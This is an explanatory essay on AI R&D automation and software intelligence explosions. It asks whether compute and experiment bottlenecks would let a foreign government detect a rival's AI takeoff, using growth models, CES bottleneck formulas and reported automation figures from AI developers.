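# Would compute and experiment bottlenecks make a rival's AI takeoff visible from outside?

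## What is an AI takeoff, and what would it mean for a rival to see one?

An AI takeoff is a period when AI progress accelerates sharply because AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. For most of the field's history, people did that research, and its pace depended on how many skilled researchers a laboratory could hire and how much computing hardware it could buy. AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to research and engineer new ones, makes progress depend less on hiring. Each better system adds to the research workforce, which can then produce a still better system.

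Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a state could use an AI takeoff to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, and that this prospect could prompt rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. A government that wrongly suspects a takeoff could do the same if it has no way to check.

A signature is a trace of AI development that another state can detect without the developer's cooperation, such as a new data centre in a satellite photograph. Warning time is the time between the first reliable signature and the point when a response would come too late. Reassurance means giving a rival good grounds to believe that a feared development is not under way.

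### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the underlying idea in 1965, in a passage that Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reproduces. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

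Good's argument starts with a machine that already outdoes people at everything, but the present debate starts earlier, with systems that are good at AI research and may be poor at much else. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, calls the end point "recursive self-improvement", meaning that an AI system can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable. But a takeoff could begin without it. In one of the futures Anthropic describes, people continue to choose the research directions and judge the results while AI does most of the rest, and the gains still compound.

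The 1965 passage also covers only design, leaving out the hardware the machines would run on and the time needed to build and test each successor. These omissions matter a great deal to an outside observer because hardware is the part of AI development that takes up space, draws power and has to be made or bought.

### Compute and its uses

Compute means computing hardware and the calculations it performs. AI developers use it mainly for training, experiments and inference. Training produces a model through a long calculation that adjusts its internal numbers until the model performs well on large amounts of data or on practice tasks. Experiments test research ideas, usually at a smaller scale, before a developer commits to a full training run. Inference means running a finished model, for paying customers or for the developer's own staff.

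Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes software progress as a matter of trying ideas and seeing which of them work. Researchers supply the ideas and the code, compute runs the tests, and neither is much use without the other. When AI systems do the researchers' work, that labour also uses compute, in the form of inference. A developer then has to divide the same stock of chips between the AI researchers and their experiments.

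Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of AI capability. If a new training method halves the compute needed, the developer can train an equally capable model on half the chips, or a better model on all of them, without changing the building or the machines inside it. In the literature, "software" includes more than algorithms. Chan and colleagues also count advances in data, code, training environments and research management. A software intelligence explosion is a takeoff that comes from software advances alone, with the stock of hardware fixed.

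### Three feedback loops with different speeds

Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes three loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, data and training methods, which developers use to make better AI systems. In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes machines that TSMC uses). The same number of factories then produces more powerful chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine and transport materials and build more factories, which increases the number of chips.

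In each loop, an improvement takes time to produce better AI. For software the main delay is training, which Forethought puts at about three months for a new leading model. Some improvements take less time, since developers can refine a model in days to months after its main training run. Chan and colleagues say a developer can then put an improved system to work on research almost immediately. Factories have to adopt new chip technology and then make a useful stock of chips, which takes many months. Building a new chip factory takes years.

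Forethought also expects the loops to start in that order. Software research is entirely digital, and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data needed to automate them. Chip research relies on specialised knowledge that researchers pass on to apprentices, and its experiments are physical. Automating chip production would require capable robots across an entire supply chain, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

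This ordering makes a takeoff harder to see from outside, because the loop likely to start first is also the fastest and needs the least new construction. It can run within a single company, whereas the chip technology loop would probably involve firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States, and activity spread across so many places would be unlikely to go unnoticed. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, a rapid software explosion comes first and slows after the equivalent of roughly a thousandfold increase in compute, and the slower hardware loops follow. A government that waited for new factories as evidence of a takeoff would miss the software explosion in that scenario.

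The loops can also overlap, since software research would continue while better chips arrived. The delays might also shrink as AI systems found quicker ways to train models or build plants. The figures above therefore describe the start of a takeoff better than its later course.

### How far automation had come by late 2026

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Chan and colleagues report that the share of the company's R&D work that AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic also proposes that the public track how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers allocate their compute.

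AI's share of the work looks different by other measures. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. But code is the easiest part of the work to count, and Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity over quality. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the company's estimate that AI-driven work took about 12% of its R&D compute in one week of mid-July. The 12% and 26% figures cover different dates and count different things, so little can be concluded from the gap between them.

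People still choose the problems that AI agents work on. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best that the strong model could achieve. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

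OpenAI published a comparable account, *Research acceleration* (2026), in September. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total human working time. Running time measures activity, and the agents still needed a good deal of steering. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

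Chinese developers have stated similar ambitions. At the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum in March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year and spoke of an "implementable and actionable path" towards it (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). The speech is evidence of intent, but a foreign government could not tell from it how much research Xiaomi's models actually do.

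The American figures have their own weakness, since the companies chose what to measure and when to publish. They still show that more than one leading developer is automating AI R&D and that the extent of automation can change a great deal within half a year, but this doesn't establish a takeoff, which depends on the pace of progress. However, the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives one outside estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

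### Three things an outsider might learn

"Seeing" a takeoff could mean learning that certain hardware exists, what that hardware is doing, or how fast the resulting AI's capability is growing. An observer who knows one of these doesn't necessarily know the others, and they get harder to learn in roughly that order.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) compares two illustrative disclosures by an AI company. In one, research aimed at raising capabilities takes 66% of the company's compute. In the other, it takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. A rival could not tell the two cases apart by counting the company's chips, yet they have very different implications for the rival.

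OpenAI's report describes a real case of such a shift. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Over the following week, in the training and experimental workloads that OpenAI analysed, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss, so the total hardly moved. Someone who could see only the total would have had little reason to suspect a change.

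Capability growth is harder still to observe, and the best evidence for this comes from outsiders who were given access to a developer's internal data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed data that Anthropic provided from mid-August to late October 2026 and interviewed the company's employees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it. A foreign government that relies on satellite images and published test results will find capability growth even harder to judge than researchers with this access did.

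A rival can also learn from a developer's own disclosures. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. Such a disclosure is useful to a rival, but it depends on the developer's honesty and its home country's rules, so it is not a signature in the sense used here. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their new systems internally first, and conclude that substantial automation could occur without outsiders seeing it.

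### The question as two links

The hope that a takeoff would be visible depends on two assumptions. The first is that a takeoff would require more compute than the rival already has. The second is that others would notice the additional compute, and how the rival uses it, in time to respond.

The need for compute is worth taking seriously. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for progress, one that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. Anthropic allows that the binding constraint could turn out to be how fast chips can be made or how fast the electricity grid can expand. But Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

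But even if we knew that a takeoff requires more compute, that wouldn't settle whether outsiders could detect one. Suppose a takeoff requires twice the compute a rival now owns, and the rival is already on course to double its compute within a year to serve more customers. An observer could count every new building correctly and still see only the expansion everyone expected, because the takeoff would differ from ordinary commercial growth only in how the rival used the machines.

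A compute shortage might also produce visible signs late or not at all. A takeoff could begin with software advances on existing chips and run short of compute only months later. New construction would then be a true sign of the takeoff, but it would appear after much of the acceleration had already happened. A shortage may slow a takeoff without stopping it, and the rival could accept the slower pace and build nothing unusual.

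If a rival already owns enough compute for a takeoff, there may be no additional chips or buildings to look for. An outside observer would then have to rely on whatever activity they can detect at the rival's existing data centres and on the capabilities the developer chooses to show.

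## How could AI progress accelerate on computers that already exist?

The software loop can run on a fixed stock of chips because better software lets the same chips do more research. When models need less compute to run, the chips can run more copies of an AI researcher, and better training methods can make each copy more capable.

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more effort, which works against the loop. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

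### The workforce that existing chips could run

Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers a single developer could run. They divide the amount of text that the developer's chips can generate in a day by the amount that an AI system generates while doing a day's research. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute for about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 5 × 10^5 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a working day. The division gives

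10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or about 20 million researcher equivalents. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the range runs from 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers.

The calculation assumes that the company devotes all its inference compute to research. A company that kept nine tenths of it for paying customers would have about 2 million researcher equivalents on the central figure, still far more than any company employs. A more serious weakness is the assumption that expert-level systems will need about as much compute to run as today's models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers that the first systems able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of "thinking" to match one second of an expert's thought.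 Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand people. The automated workforce would start at about the size of today's human one and grow as the systems came to need less compute.

That growth could be quick. The price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task, and Chan and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the fall to software. They calculate that at that pace a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

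Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that in standard growth models, researchers are interchangeable. If that were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The figure of 20 million therefore applies only once AI systems reach expert level across all of AI research. They had not done so by September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

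### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Eth and Davidson use a toy model to weigh a growing workforce against harder problems. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers.

Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing.

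Now suppose that each doubling requires only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling requires three papers and takes a month and a half, and the third takes just over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so if the pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Physical limits on what a given computer can do would eventually end the acceleration, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

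Progress continues at a constant rate if each doubling of software quality takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. Researchers express this with r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the constant case r is exactly 1. Progress slows if r is lower and accelerates if it is higher, and r is about 0.6 in the slowing example and about 1.7 in the accelerating one.

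A government that knew its rival's r was below 1 would still have reason to worry about the first year after full automation. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and software quality is doubling every month when full automation arrives. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows, but software still improves about thirtyfold in less than a year. Forethought compares this, very roughly, with the yearly improvement that leading AI systems now get from hardware and software together. The improvement would also come when AI was already good enough to do all AI research.

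### The growth model

The usual mathematical version comes from the economics of innovation. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where:

- A is software quality, which covers both how cheaply AI systems run and how capable they are.
- dA/dt is the rate at which software quality improves over time.
- E is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for their speed and skill.
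- λ (lambda) is the effect of extra labour on the pace of research. Doubling E multiplies the pace by 2^λ.
- β (beta) is the rate at which improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = E^λ ÷ A^β

More labour raises the growth rate, and better software lowers it because the easy improvements have gone. While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI systems do all of it, E depends on A, because better software lets the same chips supply more research labour. Chan and colleagues assume that the two grow in proportion, so that E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

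(dA/dt) ÷ A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, which makes the exponent positive, and falls if λ is smaller. Because r = λ/β, λ > β is the same condition as r > 1.

The step from A to E is sound when software becomes more efficient to run, since halving the compute that each automated researcher needs doubles the number of researchers a developer can run. The step is less secure when training methods improve, because the developer then gets better researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues concede that it may be wrong to treat the two as equivalent.

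Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in their worked example, which makes r about 1.4. λ exceeds β by 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, an estimate of the recent doubling time for training efficiency from software improvements alone. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. Those nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

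The formula also gives the path between those two points:

| Doubling | Length (months) | Time since start (months) | Pace afterwards, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 times |

Most of the acceleration comes late. After ten and a half months, progress is a little over twice as fast as at the start, which an outsider could easily mistake for an unusually productive year. The last four doublings take just over three months. A rival that waited for unmistakable evidence of acceleration would have little time left to respond.

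This timetable depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace of research. Many economists would consider that high, because researchers working in parallel duplicate effort and have to wait for one another's results. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden use 0.6. With that value and the same r, Chan and colleagues' formula makes each doubling take about 89% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead of 17 months. So a rival could work out from r whether progress would accelerate, but would also need λ to work out how abruptly.

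### What history suggests about r

Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, but r can be estimated from research done by people. If software quality grew at a steady rate in the past, the equation implies that r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software quality doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of effort, r was 1.4.

Chan and colleagues take their values of λ and β from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated them in 2025 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The central estimates of r for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. For language models, which matter most here, the central estimate is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision, it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning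 runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning extend below the threshold, so they are compatible with progress that fades.

The measure of research effort is a weak point. Ho and Whitfill had no direct record of it, so they used the volume of published research in each field instead. But fields borrow from one another. Modern language models, for instance, depend on a way of connecting network layers that came from computer vision. A narrow count misses such contributions, while a broad one includes work that had no influence. If the omitted research grew more slowly than the counted research, total effort also grew more slowly than the count, and the true r is higher; the reverse holds if it grew faster. The published record also leaves out much of companies' private research.

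Forethought looked at a wider range of software. Its evidence includes an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that r is 1.4 for computer vision, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for some other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, Forethought compared a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. That gives an r of about 4, though Forethought warns against putting much weight on it.

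Forethought allowed for kinds of progress that these figures miss, and its best guess was an r between 1 and 4. It lowered this range to between about 0.5 and 2 for a world where the stock of hardware stops growing. Much of the evidence comes from Epoch and relies on counting researchers or publications, so a flaw in that method would affect most of the estimates at once, even though they cover different fields.

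### How much progress could fit into a year?

Davidson and Houlden used estimates like these to calculate odds. They simulated what would happen after a company replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, all thinking 30 times as fast as a human. They held compute constant and drew the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges.

They concluded that a software intelligence explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and gave about a 20% chance to it compressing more than ten years into that time. They put the chance of compressing more than three years into four months or less at about 40%, and more than ten years at about 10%. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent overall pace, to which they assume compute and software contributed equally. Three years of progress from software alone therefore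 requires software to advance as far as it recently did in six.

Much of the result comes from the size of the first jump. Davidson and Houlden expect full automation to immediately speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. At the median, software would supply about four years of overall progress in one year, even with no further acceleration. An r above 1 is therefore not necessary for the outcome they consider 60% likely, but it becomes important for the ten-year outcome, which also requires a lot of room for improvement. Chan and colleagues' timetable omits the jump, so it starts at today's pace and all of its acceleration comes from the feedback loop.

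The evidence for the jump is thin. It includes a survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times, and a simple economic model that gives a 15-fold speed-up for software. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because less capable systems would have found many of the easy improvements before full automation. The main conclusion still held in a variant where AI speeds up research gradually leading up to full automation.

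For r, they used a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started from Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raised it to about 4, because that estimate left out gains in capability and improvements made after a model's main training. They then lowered it to 1.2, partly because compute is scarce and partly because they expect returns to worsen as software nears its limits. These adjustments rely heavily on judgement, and several are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold.

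The limits are even less certain. Davidson and Houlden compared the computing needed to train a future AI researcher with estimates of what a human brain does over a lifetime of learning, then guessed how far a better design could improve on the brain. They estimated that efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten. With their median values, progress accelerates at first and begins to slow after efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten. They say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers, but their broader finding depends less on any one of them. They found that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast, but would be very unlikely to be 30 times as fast without a new kind of AI.

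### Acceleration before full automation

Both of Forethought's papers begin with AI that can do all AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress could accelerate sooner. They define self-sustaining acceleration as the point where AI systems can speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. People may still be doing part of the research at that point.

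Their test can be expressed using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks. In recent years, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. On their figures, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For AI to keep up this pace without more people or chips, a seven-point gain would have to triple effective research effort, which means each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

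Cunningham and colleagues then compare the threshold with engineers' reported productivity gains. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold of 15% a point would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so on this calculation AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

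The result is only weakly reassuring, because the gain per point seems to be rising and the survey predates most of the rise in autonomous work that Anthropic reported between March and August 2026. The threshold could also be too high. It rests on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of tenfold growth a year. With that figure and no other change, their formula puts the threshold at about 7% a point, which 9% would already exceed. However, research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. More effort for the same progress would mean a lower return on effort. In a note for METR, two of the researchers behind the formula call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and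 say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Tadepalli also starts from partial automation, and separates two kinds of improvement that a single measure of software quality combines. Efficiency is the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Larger capability without more efficiency makes the company spread the same compute over more tasks, so it gains no additional labour.

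For efficiency, Tadepalli compares the falling cost of reaching a fixed level of performance with the growth of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), close to the threshold. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI models complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. On Tadepalli's assumptions about how research work divides into short and long tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend due to growing compute, the return for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold, although the interval from 0.60 to 8.22 includes values below it.

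Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its plausible range. In 49% of them, both conditions held and a software intelligence explosion occurred. The efficiency condition held in 56% and the capability condition in 85%, so studying either one alone would have made an explosion look more likely. The 49% figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion.

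In the simulations, the outcome depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth by this measure produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Yet published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli's main source infers it from the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A foreign government could follow those prices too, but it could not learn from them how efficient a rival's unreleased models had become.

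### What the estimates leave out

Some omissions make the published values of r too low. Most estimates cover only the main phase of training and leave out later improvements, such as further training on practice tasks and better software for letting models use tools. They also tend to measure progress as reaching the same result with fewer resources, although a more capable researcher may find things that no number of weaker ones would. Similarly, Tadepalli's model treats AI that is better than the best people at choosing research directions as only more efficient at that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

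Other omissions make a takeoff look faster or broader than it would be. Economists tested these growth models on economies and industries that grew by a few percent a year. The equations give infinite progress in a finite time when the workforce is unlimited, which is impossible because some problems have to be solved in sequence. Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses the work to understand it or check that it is safe. Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues note that internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI systems can generate their own practice material in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Feedback is slower and more expensive in fields that depend on physical experiments, such as biology.

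For this reason Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow from broad acceleration. AI might rapidly get better at improving algorithms, and at other work with checkable answers, while its other abilities grew much more slowly. It might also speed up only some parts of AI development. If a piece of software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, even perfect engineering can only double its speed. Progress would surge, then stall until AI could help with the remaining parts. Even a narrow acceleration by a rival could be serious if its fastest-growing abilities included cyberattack, which is also digital work with quick feedback.

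Some gaps could make estimates of r either too high or too low. The size of an automated workforce depends most directly on how much compute models need to run, but most estimates of r use the compute needed to train them. Nobody knows whether research effort produces similar returns for running and training.

Assuming fixed hardware understates how fast a real takeoff could go, because companies would keep adding chips while their software improved, and those chips would bring further progress. But the historical data come from years when compute was growing very fast. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the additional chips, which allowed more and larger experiments and made it worthwhile to use new algorithms that bring little benefit at small scale. To that extent, r on a fixed stock of hardware would be lower than the historical data suggest.

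## Would experiments and training runs hold automated research back?

The growth model treats research labour as the only input to better software, although researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If the stock of chips is fixed, the compute for these tests doesn't grow with the automated workforce. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion therefore expect much of that workforce to end up waiting for results.

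The experiments may also have to be large. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that algorithms that suit GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, might be bad for the far larger GPT-4. Near-frontier experiments, which are close in scale to the largest current models, produce more reliable results but use many more chips.

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay by a researcher who trains language models, describes much of the work as trial and error. Researchers look through data, build intuitions and gamble on large training runs. The developers of one model, Tülu 3, found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following data also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning, which the essay calls a lucky find. The researcher also doubted that companies short of chips would give AI systems doing research free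 use of large amounts of compute. That prediction now looks weaker, because AI-driven work used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026.

### The CES model and its ceilings

The CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function is a standard economic formula for output that needs two inputs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, applies it to AI research:

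Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where:

- Y is the pace of software progress.
- K is experiment compute.
- L is research labour, whether human or automated.
- α (alpha) is the weight of compute relative to labour, between 0 and 1.
- ρ (rho) is how well one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

In this formula, the pace of progress is a kind of average of compute and labour, and ρ determines how much the scarcer input lowers that average. Economists often express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ). If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so each is of limited use without the other. If ρ is positive, σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

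Complements produce a ceiling. Suppose compute, labour and the pace of progress all equal 1 today, and the two inputs have equal weights of ½. Compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the formula reduces to

Y = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

At ρ = −0.2 this is 2^5, so research can never go faster than 32 times today's pace, however many automated researchers there are and however clever they become. At ρ = −0.5 it is 2^2, or 4 times today's pace. The formula also shows how quickly research would approach the ceiling:

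| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 times | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 times | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | none |

With ten times the labour, the pace is two to three times today's in every row. An observer could therefore infer very little from a rival's early progress about whether a bottleneck lay ahead.

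Nobody has measured ρ well for AI research, so people usually borrow estimates from other industries. Forethought puts estimates from the wider economy between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies a ceiling between about 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimated σ of 0.7 for American manufacturing and concluded that a software explosion would die out before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

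### How far ahead a bottlenecked rival could get

A ceiling limits the pace of progress without stopping it. The size of the resulting lead depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. In the worked example by Chan and colleagues, β is about 1, so the amount added to software quality each month depends only on research effort. Software quality has recently doubled every 4.5 months. A developer that starts at 1 and continues at that rate reaches about 6 after a year.

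Now suppose a rival has unlimited automated labour from the first day but adds no chips. With a ceiling of 32, it gains 32 times today's monthly amount and reaches about 60 after a year, nearly ten times the ordinary developer's level. With a ceiling of 4, it reaches about 8, barely ahead of the ordinary developer, because the difficulty of finding further improvements has cancelled most of the benefit.

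But a real rival would keep buying chips, and the ceiling rises in proportion to compute. If the rival's research effort stays at 32 times the ordinary developer's throughout the year, the rival reaches about 170. If the multiple is only 4, it reaches about 22. That is roughly three and a half times the ordinary developer's level, and has much the same effect as owning three and a half times as many chips. Even a severe bottleneck would then leave the rival with a substantial lead, and an observer would see only chip purchases at the usual rate.

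### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for AI companies themselves. They collected 27 firm-years of data (each covering one company for one year) on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per employee. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions will not. If each company keeps the cost of its research as low as possible, then

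ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the cost of an employee and p is the price of a unit of compute. If employees become twice as expensive relative to compute and companies respond by doubling the compute per employee, σ is 1. A larger response means a higher σ.

With raw compute as the input, the estimate of σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34). If that is right, compute and labour are strong substitutes, the formula has no ceiling, and a takeoff on existing chips depends only on whether r exceeds 1.

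Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x × K/T

T is the compute used for training, so K/T is the number of full-size training runs the research compute could support. The factor x accounts for learning from smaller runs. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size run, x is 1,000.

With this input, the estimate of σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and hardware is fixed, software progress can explode only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. They consider that condition implausible because human researchers alone could then produce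 an explosion.

The two results differ because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth and the largest training run grows a hundredfold, a test at 1% of the largest run costs ten times as much as before. Over the period of the study, compute took a growing share of companies' research spending. If companies were buying raw compute, they bought so much more as the price fell that their total bill rose, which suggests substitutes. If they were buying near-frontier experiments, they kept paying for them as the price rose, which suggests complements.

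### Why the estimates are weak

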